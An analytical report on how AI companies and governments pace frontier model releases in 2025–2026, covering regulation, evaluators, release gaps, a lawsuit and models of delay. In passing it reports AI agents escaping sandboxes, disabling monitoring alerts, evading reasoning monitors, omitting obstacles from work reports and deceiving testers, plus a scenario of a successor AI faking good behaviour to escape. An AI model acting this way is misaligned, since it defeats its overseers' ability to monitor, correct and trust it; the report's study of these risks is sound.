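Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model reaches, or is certain to reach, a set amount of training computation. The notice may arrive long before launch, but the developer doesn't have to wait for an answer. Signatories of the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, normally submit their safety report by the day of release. A company acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days later if it provides an interim one. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall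 a model, a power that the other three sets of rules don't give any public authority.

These laws don't explain the 13 days between GPT-5.6's preview and its launch. OpenAI had published a system card with the preview on 26 June, and neither California nor the EU required it to wait after that before launching the model.

The American state laws may not last in their current form. The law firm Pillsbury noted in June that a bipartisan draft in Congress would create a federal framework and temporarily override some of them.

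### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, another voluntary measure from the administration. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies committed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. The audits are meant to be independent, but the accord creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

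A board can learn things from an independent audit that its executives would rather not tell it. But an audit changes a release date only if a bad result has consequences, and under a voluntary accord each company decides what those are. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra one day before the accord was signed, so at least one signatory's internal checks could already stop a product.

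### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic promised in September to bring in embedded evaluators and has since started working with METR, SecureBio (a nonprofit that studies biological threats), and the consulting firm Accenture. Amodei writes in the November essay that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators.

The promise is to give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. How much they would see depends on which employee, because Anthropic can restrict its fully unredacted Risk Reports to a smaller group of staff. An evaluator with an ordinary employee's access could miss the most important document about a model's dangers. An evaluator with the smaller group's access would see far more than outside testers usually do in a few days with a nearly finished model.

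Evaluators don't automatically have the right to publish what they see. Because Anthropic cut material from METR's October assessment, readers have to trust METR's judgement instead of checking it. It therefore matters a great deal whether an evaluator can at least publish an unfavourable conclusion and say that the company removed the evidence.

In Amodei's proposal, evaluators assess whether the company's safety practices are adequate and "operate as described", but they can't veto a release. At Anthropic, Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide on releases, so an evaluator can delay one only by persuading them or by making it embarrassing to go ahead.

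Embedded evaluators could settle questions that outsiders can't, such as whether Anthropic was really ready to start pretraining in November, or whether staff are keeping a new model out of capability research during its 14-day waiting period. They can also start before a model is finished, so their work need not delay the release. But Anthropic invited them and can presumably ask them to leave, which is one reason to put the arrangement into law.

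### Amodei's plan for legislation

Amodei had been asking for legal limits since June, when Anthropic published *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The policy proposed giving governments legal power to stop or discourage the release of any model with a significant catastrophic risk. At least one independent evaluator would have to publish a review of each developer's tests and risk reports. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, Amodei compared AI models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and wanted the release of models that failed high safety standards to be "blocked or reversed".

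By November, after the summer's incidents, Amodei wanted the law to cover what happens inside companies as well. Amodei's new outline has five principles:

- Companies would complete a risk assessment each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test frontier models.
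- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.
- The government would pace the frontier by holding back models whose abilities had outrun their safety and security.

As Amodei words it, the waiting period restricts only the use of a model to make future models more capable, so a company could release and sell the model during that time. The rule is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, where people no longer take part in the work or understand it.

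The power to block would affect release dates more directly. It would cover commercial releases, training and internal use that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". Amodei wants officials to follow a defined administrative process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". A company would then know who had made the decision and why, which would answer much of the criticism of how the government handled GPT-5.6.

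Amodei also wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees with both points but thinks lawsuits alone wouldn't be enough, because the incentives they create don't match the danger.

### Self-interest and weak limits

Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to control. In June, Axios had predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance.

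Anthropic has a conflict of interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to Amodei's September essay partly because Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public. A rule that slows everyone down would benefit the leading company. A mandatory wait would also make it harder for a competitor to overtake it by quickly turning one breakthrough into another.

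The details of Anthropic's proposals fit the accusation less well. The June framework would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations), and only if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research. That exempts nearly every start-up. The waiting period might even hurt the leader most. If "significantly greater capabilities" means greater than those of the best existing models, a company catching up could start using its new model immediately while Anthropic had to wait.

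Karpf's deeper objection is to letting the industry regulate itself. The November plan partly addresses this by letting an agency lengthen the wait and the government block models. The main risk of capture would then be in who writes the thresholds and who qualifies as a licensed tester, and Anthropic will have a lot of influence over both if legislators start from its draft.

Other critics think the plan is too weak. Lifland supports the risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators but would make the waiting period longer and also wants an agreement with China. Lifland thinks the science of assessing these risks is so undeveloped that officials will have to make contested judgement calls when they decide whether to block a model. Lifland would still give them that power, because that is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

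Lifland instead prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research and development. Inspectors could enforce it without deciding how dangerous a particular model is, which would avoid some of the testing problems that made Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol so hard to judge. They would still have to distinguish computing power used for research from that used to serve customers, and a cap would slow harmless research as well as dangerous research. Amodei's approach puts the burden on the riskiest models, but only if officials can identify them in time.

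## How consistently companies pace their releases

A company paces its releases consistently if it slows down each time it finds a comparable safety problem, even when nobody outside knows about the problem. Measuring this would require knowing how often each company found a serious problem and how often it then delayed something. Until a law lets officials or evaluators regularly see inside the companies, outsiders have to rely on company announcements and on what reporters, former staff and lawsuits add. These sources give an incomplete record of the delays and a much less complete record of the problems.

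### How good the evidence is

A stated intention, such as a signature on an open letter, is the weakest public evidence of pacing. A company gives up almost nothing by stating one, and if it never acts, it can say it hasn't yet had reason to. A dated announcement of a delay is better, because people can check it against what the company does next. A disclosed sacrifice or a change in the model is better still, because a company is less likely to give up a planned launch, or add monitoring that interrupts its customers' work, just for show. The best evidence is confirmation by an outsider who could look at the schedule and test results and check that the release would otherwise have gone ahead.

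The table sorts the main cases by the best public evidence for each.

| Best public evidence | Case | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation by an outsider with access | GPT-5.6, staggered release, June–July 2026 | Any sign that OpenAI would have waited without the government's request |
| Disclosed cost or change | Claude Mythos Preview, kept off general sale, April 2026 | The date Anthropic would otherwise have chosen |
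| Disclosed cost or change | OpenAI's long-running model, internal use paused, 2026 | When the pause began and how long it lasted |
| Disclosed cost or change | OpenAI's training pauses, July–August 2026 | Exact dates for most of them, and an independent check of the computing figures |
| Disclosed cost or change | GPT-6 Astra, later release, August–September 2026 | The planned launch date |
| Disclosed cost or change | GPT-6.1 Astra, cancelled, September 2026 | The test scores behind the decision |
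| Disclosed cost or change | Anthropic's next model, later pretraining, November 2026 | Proof that the training run was ready to start |
| Dated announcement | OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | Any sign that the delay changed the model |
| Statement without dates or a named model | Anthropic's summer training pause, delayed internal use and pause on general releases, 2026 | Which models, for how long, and what result ends the wait |
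| Stated intention | Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, announced November 2026 | A model that has gone through it |

Only the delay that the government requested has outside confirmation. The White House official who confirmed the Astra delay knew only what OpenAI had told the administration, and METR's investigators at OpenAI were studying the agents' behavior, not the release schedule.

Only one of these cases is from 2025, and most came after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, when regulators, reporters and the companies' own staff were paying unusual attention. Five months is too short to show whether companies pace releases consistently. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* suggested that Astra might be the first public example of a company slowing a frontier model specifically over cybersecurity. That may be true of slowing development, but Anthropic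 had kept Mythos Preview off general sale for the same reason four months earlier.

### What the record leaves out

Companies rarely publish planned release dates, so it is hard to say how late a model is. OpenAI did publish one for its open-weight model, and the planned date for GPT-6.1 Astra is known only because a newspaper learned of its cancellation. In the other cases, the length of the delay is either the company's own figure or a guess.

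A delay can also have several causes. OpenAI delayed its open-weight model twice, once for research and once for safety tests, and without Altman's explanations the two delays would have looked the same to outsiders. A company that is short of chips or unhappy with a model's quality has a reason to attribute the delay to caution.

Investors may not punish a company for announcing a delay, even if it has just gone public, as Anthropic had. Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% at the opening on the day Amodei announced the pretraining delay. One morning's trading doesn't prove much, though, especially as rumours about an encryption breakthrough at Anthropic had spread over the weekend.

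Some delays get almost no attention. Anthropic's summer training pause became public only after the company had said it didn't need one, and OpenAI may have had a second pause that few people noticed. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, but in early October, Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reported that the company had paused training on its most advanced models until more safeguards were in place. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) also listed a halt to such training among OpenAI's actions of the previous few weeks. Neither article gives dates, and both could be late reports of the August pause. Still, together they make it more believable that safety problems slowed OpenAI again in the autumn. The only earlier evidence was an unsourced comment under a blog post.

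These gaps could make the companies look better or worse than they are, because there may be no public record that a company delayed a release or went ahead with one despite a serious problem.

### What the release dates show

If pacing had a large effect on products, the gaps between releases should be longer. The table below lists the main general releases of 2025 and 2026, with the days since the company's previous one in brackets. It leaves out smaller, cheaper and specialised models. Google's column lists its Pro models, starting with the first public version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, as well as the first Gemini 4 model.

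| OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, 27 Feb 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 Feb 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 Mar 2025 |
| o3, 16 Apr 2025 (48) | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 (87) | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 Nov 2025 (238) |
| GPT-5, 7 Aug 2025 (113) | Claude Opus 4.1, 5 Aug 2025 (75) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 Feb 2026 (93) |
| GPT-5.1, 12 Nov 2025 (97) | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 Nov 2025 (111) | Gemini 4 Argon, 13 Oct 2026 (236) |
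| GPT-5.2, 11 Dec 2025 (29) | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 Feb 2026 (73) | |
| GPT-5.4, 5 Mar 2026 (84) | Claude Opus 4.7, 16 Apr 2026 (70) | |
| GPT-5.5, 23 Apr 2026 (49) | Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May 2026 (42) | |
| GPT-5.6, 9 July 2026 (77) | Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 (12) | |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 Sept 2026 (56) | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 Sept 2026 (84) | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 Nov 2026 (75) | Claude Fable 5.2, 9 Nov 2026 (69) | |

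OpenAI's releases up to and including GPT-5.6 came an average of 71 days apart. The two gaps since then, which cover the training pauses, the Astra delay and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, average about 66 days. Anthropic's releases averaged 67 days apart up to Fable 5 and about 77 since. OpenAI sped up slightly during the months when it was talking most about slowing down, while Anthropic slowed down slightly. With only two recent gaps for each company, neither change is strong evidence of a trend.

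The release dates show that neither company has stopped selling stronger models or slowed down drastically. Up to November 2026, both released new flagship models about as often as before.

The time between releases can't show that the delays were fake, because the gaps ordinarily vary too much. OpenAI's range from 29 to 113 days, so the 27 days between its warning about Astra and the launch don't stand out. If the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra had launched in mid-October, OpenAI's last gap would have been two gaps of 42 and 33 days, but the actual gap of 75 days also looks normal.

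Anthropic's longest gap between releases in the table is 111 days, so its current pause on general releases also will not stand out from the company's history unless it lasts until about the end of February 2027.

The result also depends on which models count as flagships. Some people would include Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released on 29 September 2025, and doing so splits the 111-day gap into 55 and 56 days. The dates also don't show how much more capable each model was than the last, or how long staff had been using it before customers could.

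Google has by far the longest gaps and would rank first if pacing were judged by dates alone, but caution isn't the obvious explanation. During the 236 days before Gemini 4 Argon, Google released four new models in its cheaper Flash line, and it doesn't seem to have given safety as the reason for the wait.

### Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Google has used staged access, its closest parallel to what OpenAI and Anthropic have done. It released Gemini 4 Argon through its Fairwind Program on 30 September 2026 and to everyone on 13 October. Gemini 4 Carbon entered Fairwind on 28 October without a date for its general launch. This would be stronger evidence of pacing if Google had published a safety problem that it used the time to fix, or a test that Carbon has to pass.

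Neither Meta nor xAI seems to have a comparable safety delay on record. Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July and published the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, on 10 August. xAI, now part of SpaceX, released Grok 4.5 in July and Grok 4.7 in September.

Meta also had reason to consider slowing down. Axios reports that Meta, like Anthropic, had seen models behave in internal tests much like the OpenAI agents that escaped their sandbox. If several companies found similar problems and only OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had slowed down, then practice across the industry is inconsistent. But OpenAI and Anthropic may have had worse problems, or Meta may have stopped some work without announcing it.

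Several Chinese developers release their models in stages too:

- Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights 11 days later.
- Alibaba previewed its largest Qwen3.8 model on 19 July and published the weights 24 days later.
- DeepSeek previewed V4-Pro on 24 April and made the official release on 13 August, 111 days later.

DeepSeek's wait is longer than any delay OpenAI or Anthropic has announced. But a preview also lets a developer fix bugs, collect feedback and win customers early, and these developers do not appear to have presented the waits as safety measures. A published safety test from the 11 or 24 days before Moonshot and Alibaba released their weights would be much stronger evidence of safety work than the dates.

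The comparison is somewhat unfair to companies behind the frontier, because a developer may have less reason to delay a model that is less capable than one already on sale. It is also unfair to OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish more about their failures than most of their competitors do and so give critics more to criticize.

### Late and missing system cards

A late system card is a sign that the company either hadn't finished its safety work by the launch or didn't think the public needed to see it. In 2025, several companies launched models without system cards. Google published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after the model became available. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without one, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its card about six weeks later.

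Since California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, companies have taken a legal risk if they release a new frontier model without publishing a report on it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards have also become long and sometimes unflattering. How a company responds to bad results is a harder question in 2026 than whether it publishes them.

OpenAI's card for the GPT-6.2 models reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement. The model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for admitting the High rating "rather than dodging". He thought the extra monitoring and alignment checks were "not nothing", but probably not enough if it mattered most.

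According to the same card, both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. Leaving out an obstacle may be much less serious than the deception that partly led OpenAI to drop GPT-6.1 Astra, but without comparable scores outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was consistent.

### What departing staff say

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years of research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, most recently on pretraining. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he thought both companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety.

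According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon didn't call the companies' safety work fake, but thought it was too weak to withstand competitive pressure because researchers who see the dangers carry on, believing a competitor will go faster if they stop. He also thought private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to continue.

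Neither company replied to the Associated Press in time for its story. The AP noted that Anthropic had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly to Coxon, giving his personal view. He agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance of that happening within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

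Coxon worked on the kind of training that Anthropic later postponed, so he was well placed to see how the company weighed speed against caution. But the published accounts don't mention a particular release that Anthropic should have delayed, or a warning that its leaders overruled. He left almost three months before Amodei announced the pretraining delay. On the day the delay went public, he spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

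David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company after three and a half years. In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he argued that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's term for releasing a model, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Robinson thinks that this approach, "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing along with the models' abilities. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, with backup systems that stop one person's mistake from becoming a disaster.

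If Robinson is right, OpenAI's delays are exceptions to a general practice of releasing models first and fixing problems later. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, confirmed five days before the essay appeared, supports Pusateri, since OpenAI found the fault and didn't ship the model. But OpenAI made its largest changes only after its safeguards had failed in the Hugging Face attack, which supports Robinson's view.

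Others have left without explaining their reasons in such detail. By mid-August, according to Axios, OpenAI's recent departures included its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke; its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar; its chief futurist, Joshua Achiam; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams there. People change jobs for many reasons, so these departures are weak evidence about any release. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a real effort and that even more researchers would have left without the August pause. If he is right, the threat of resignations is one reason a company slows down.

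### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over how it develops and tests its models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that the company ignored warning signs, failed to monitor its experiments properly and misled the public about its safety practices. The complaint relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights a community shares.

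The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If both numbers are right and count the same thing, OpenAI had disclosed at most about a third of the incidents. The public record would then be missing most of the occasions when OpenAI had reason to slow down, so nobody could use it to work out how often the company did.

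The two numbers may not count the same thing. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) describes the 80 as escapes from containment, which could range from a brief internet connection to an attack on another company. OpenAI may have left out minor cases for sensible reasons. No court has tested the allegations yet.

California also alleges in its complaint that, in early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This would be a serious weakness in the system OpenAI relied on when it resumed its paused work.

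Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports published since the incident, the stronger safeguards, and a new framework for spotting agents that act against the company's instructions or goals. His complaint about the choice of defendant is fair, but it doesn't address the claim about undisclosed incidents.

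California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and give up any profits from them. It also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The orders could affect future releases more than the penalties would, depending on how a court counts violations. Even before a verdict, OpenAI could have to hand over schedules, incident logs and internal messages about when to stop and restart work. If those become public, outsiders could check OpenAI's account of its 2026 delays against records that weren't written for the public.

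## Whether delay reduces risk and what it costs

Even complete records of the 2026 delays would show how long the companies waited and why, but not whether waiting did any good. A delay is worthwhile if the harm it prevents is greater than the benefits it postpones plus any harm that competitors add by moving ahead in the meantime.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company has finished a model and could hold it back for six weeks. If the company releases the model today, there is a 2% chance that someone uses it to do $100 billion of damage, so the expected harm is $2 billion. Six weeks of good work on the safeguards would cut that chance to 1%. The model is worth $100 million a week to its users, who would lose $600 million by waiting. Some customers would switch to a less careful competitor, adding $200 million of expected harm.

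| Invented figures, in millions of dollars | Good safety work | Weak safety work | No safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster after the wait | 1% | 1.5% | 2% |
| Harm prevented | 1,000 | 500 | 0 |
| Benefits postponed | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Harm added by competitors | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Net value of the delay | +200 | −300 | −800 |

If staff spend the six weeks on something else, the model is as dangerous at launch as it was before the delay, and the delay is a pure loss. For the delay to break even, staff have to cut the chance of disaster to 1.2%. A delay can still be worthwhile without the company's own safety work if other people use the time, as software makers did when Project Glasswing partners told them about flaws to repair. A limited release also reduces the loss from waiting, because some users get the model during the delay.

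A company that delays a release loses sales, while other people would suffer most of the damage from an unsafe release. The company therefore has a reason to release sooner than the public would like.

Nobody knows how much delay reduces risk or how much is lost by waiting, and much of the disagreement about delay comes from different estimates of the two. People who think a model could help kill everyone will accept a very long wait for a small reduction in risk, while people who think current models can't do anything like that will look mainly at what is lost by waiting.

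### What a few weeks can achieve

In September, Amodei asked for slower progress so that risk prevention could keep up, and predicted that "Progress will still seem fast". A modest slowdown may be enough when the missing safety work is well defined and nearly finished. For example, after the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic trained a classifier against the reported weakness and resumed sales in under three weeks. Alignment work has no such clear endpoint, so a modest slowdown is more likely to be enough for fixing gaps in a classifier than for fixing a deceptive model.

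The companies also hope to set an example. Amodei says the "Race to the Top" means showing that responsible practices are possible, rather than rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Altman supported the September call for pacing. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026), he said the shift towards safety would have a downside, but one worth accepting to maintain confidence in how US companies develop AI.

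Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead the race to the top, and that this encourages other companies to join both races. He believes even Anthropic's standards are far too low, and if he is right, this strategy does more harm than good. Amodei concedes that a company can set an example without being in the lead, though less effectively, which weakens the case for staying ahead.

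Another argument for letting some people use a model early is that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything it will do, as OpenAI learned from its long-running model. A company that withholds a model until its test results look perfect may be waiting for knowledge it can get only from use. OpenAI also found that models which improved on tests built from real failures behaved more safely in ordinary use.

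This is good evidence for limited, closely monitored use, but it doesn't support an early general release. Even with few users, the model published work that OpenAI couldn't take back. A company can learn from use while delaying wider access, as OpenAI did.

### Holding back the public but not the company

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a summer 2026 post on one of the AI Futures Project's blogs, argues that delaying only the public release could make things worse. Anthropic's staff had begun using Claude Mythos Preview four months earlier.

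In one scenario, a company uses an AI internally for research, and the AI helps build a much more capable successor. The successor might try to take control once it is released into the wider world. But its goals depend on the AI that built it, so the time to intervene is earlier, when the company hands its research over to that AI. A safety check just before release may come too late. By then the successor might be able to escape, fake good behaviour or influence the decision about its own release, and the company will badly want to sell it.

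While a company delays a release, the gap grows between the models it has and the ones everyone else can see. Lawmakers and outside researchers respond to models that are months out of date, and only a small group of people can use the best ones. The author thinks that giving access to selected partners, as in Project Glasswing, provides few of the benefits of a public release.

Holding back a model probably reduces misuse in the short term, but the author thinks the longer-term effect is unclear and could be bad, because society would have to adapt to bigger jumps in capability. A public release lets other developers use the model for their own research or train on its answers. The author calls this "plausibly the biggest downside" of release but tentatively thinks the benefits outweigh it.

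The author recommends against delaying a public release unless the company also slows development and internal use. If a model can nearly or fully automate AI research, the author recommends releasing it to the public before the company uses it for that research.

The author would have released Mythos Preview soon after training because it didn't pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. This reasoning leaves out a lot of lesser harm. In late May, most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects still had no known fix, and attackers with the same model could have found many of them.

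The point about internal use is harder to dismiss. Anthropic restricted access for most of its staff for 24 hours, while the public waited for a model of the same class until 15 weeks after wider internal use began. Later delays dealt with this problem better. OpenAI postponed Astra and paused some training, and Anthropic's November measures covered pretraining and internal use as well as general release. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period comes closest to the author's preferred order, because the company can sell a new model before using it to build the next one.

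annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a stricter rule. A developer would file a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights with an auditor, then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90. The fingerprint would let the auditor check that the model staff eventually use is the one that waited.

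The proposal lets companies keep training during the wait. If it blocked training too, they would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. Researchers would also keep finding better methods, so capabilities could jump when training resumed.

### How much the delays slow progress

The same effect helps explain why a long delay in pretraining may do little to slow AI progress overall. Lifland uses a model to estimate that Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, assuming Anthropic's other research and development continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

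Waiting periods have a much larger effect in the same modelling:

| Wait before a new model can help with AI research | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, Anthropic's experiment | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, Amodei's proposal for the industry | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are also medians, and the range of possible outcomes is wide. For the 14-day wait, Lifland assumes that Anthropic keeps the rule throughout the period of rapid AI progress. Lifland assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, and calls this generous because Amodei proposed a wait only for significantly more capable models. A company that could release many small improvements without waiting would lose less time.

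Pretraining is only one way to improve AI, and smaller-scale research can continue without it. A net delay of two to three days out of 42 means this other work makes up for more than 90% of the lost time, although Amodei expects it to make up for much less. The two estimates could both be right, because Anthropic's next model could arrive several weeks late without much affecting when AI reaches a later milestone.

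The pretraining delay also happens only once, whereas a 14-day wait applies to each new model, and delaying one model can delay the next. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports a separate run of the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, in which a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days. Superintelligence comes after the two milestones in the table, so these longer delays are consistent with the effect building up over time. They don't independently confirm Lifland's estimates, because both sets of results rely on the same takeoff model.

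The effect is still limited because research continues with the best model that has finished its wait, which is only slightly less capable than the newest one. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposal would not gain the extra year or two he hoped for in September.

All of these estimates depend on how quickly AI is speeding up its own development. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) forecasts that AI will probably be able to replace all human AI researchers sometime in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down a lot. The forecast is based partly on METR's finding that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, so the forecast could be well off.

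The estimate for the pretraining delay may also leave out the effect of staffing changes at Anthropic. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that the company is also moving many researchers from capabilities work to safety. If the estimate is based on the rest of Anthropic's research continuing at full speed, it doesn't include any slowdown from those moves.

More importantly, measuring how much a delay slows capability progress does not show whether safeguards improved. Suppose security staff use the six weeks to close off a way to steal the model's weights. The risk of theft falls a lot, but the AI Futures estimate of the delay is still two to three days. If a company pauses all research for six months and does nothing useful with the time, the AI Futures model shows a long delay even though the next system is no safer.

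If the delay moves powerful AI back by only a few days, the cures and other advances that depend on powerful AI will also come only a few days later.

### The case for much longer delays

People who expect dangerous AI soon consider a few extra weeks far too short a delay. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that after six more generations of AI, Anthropic could no longer stop it. If no progress happened during any of the 14-day waits, the total delay would be 84 days. That is more than twice Gould and Bostock's estimate, but Häggström still considers it hopelessly short.

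Häggström also objects that Anthropic makes longer waits depend on what its competitors do. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whether or not others follow.

Others would wait until safety work reaches a given standard. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better, and that Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a plan in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. That would require an international agreement, because no company has a lead anywhere near that long.

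Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. He argues that companies need a lead and some market power to afford expensive monitoring and delays. He also argues that if the leaders stopped now, the companies behind them would catch up, and all of them would take more risks. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.

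A short delay may be enough to address a specific problem in one model, even if Häggström and Christiano are right about superintelligence. But if alignment needs years of work, a six-week delay helps only a little, and both sides then have to consider what competitors will do.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

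A team gets a value of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* is the enmity between teams. At full enmity, when *e* is 1, losing to a safe competitor is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, and one team reduces its safety level *s* by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so it gains ε*se*/µ on average. But it would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in those cases the reduction only adds a risk of ε, for an average loss of ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = µ/(*en*). If µ is at least *en*, they choose complete safety.

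More teams and more enmity therefore make the race more dangerous. The race is safer if µ is large, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. The table shows the chance of a disaster when µ = 2, calculated with the paper's formulas. Its percentages illustrate how the model works and are not estimates of the real risk.

| What teams know | Two teams, full enmity | Five teams, full enmity | Five teams, half enmity |
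|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

Disaster is more likely when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. Teams that know they are weak take more risks. If everyone's capability is public, the leader can see how close the next team is and give up just enough safety to stay ahead. At full enmity, the leader's safety level equals its lead (up to a maximum of 1), so a lead of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster.

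The information in the model is about capability, so this result doesn't necessarily count against openness about safety. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust they need for an agreement. An evaluator who confirms that a company's safeguards work could help build that trust without revealing how to build a better model.

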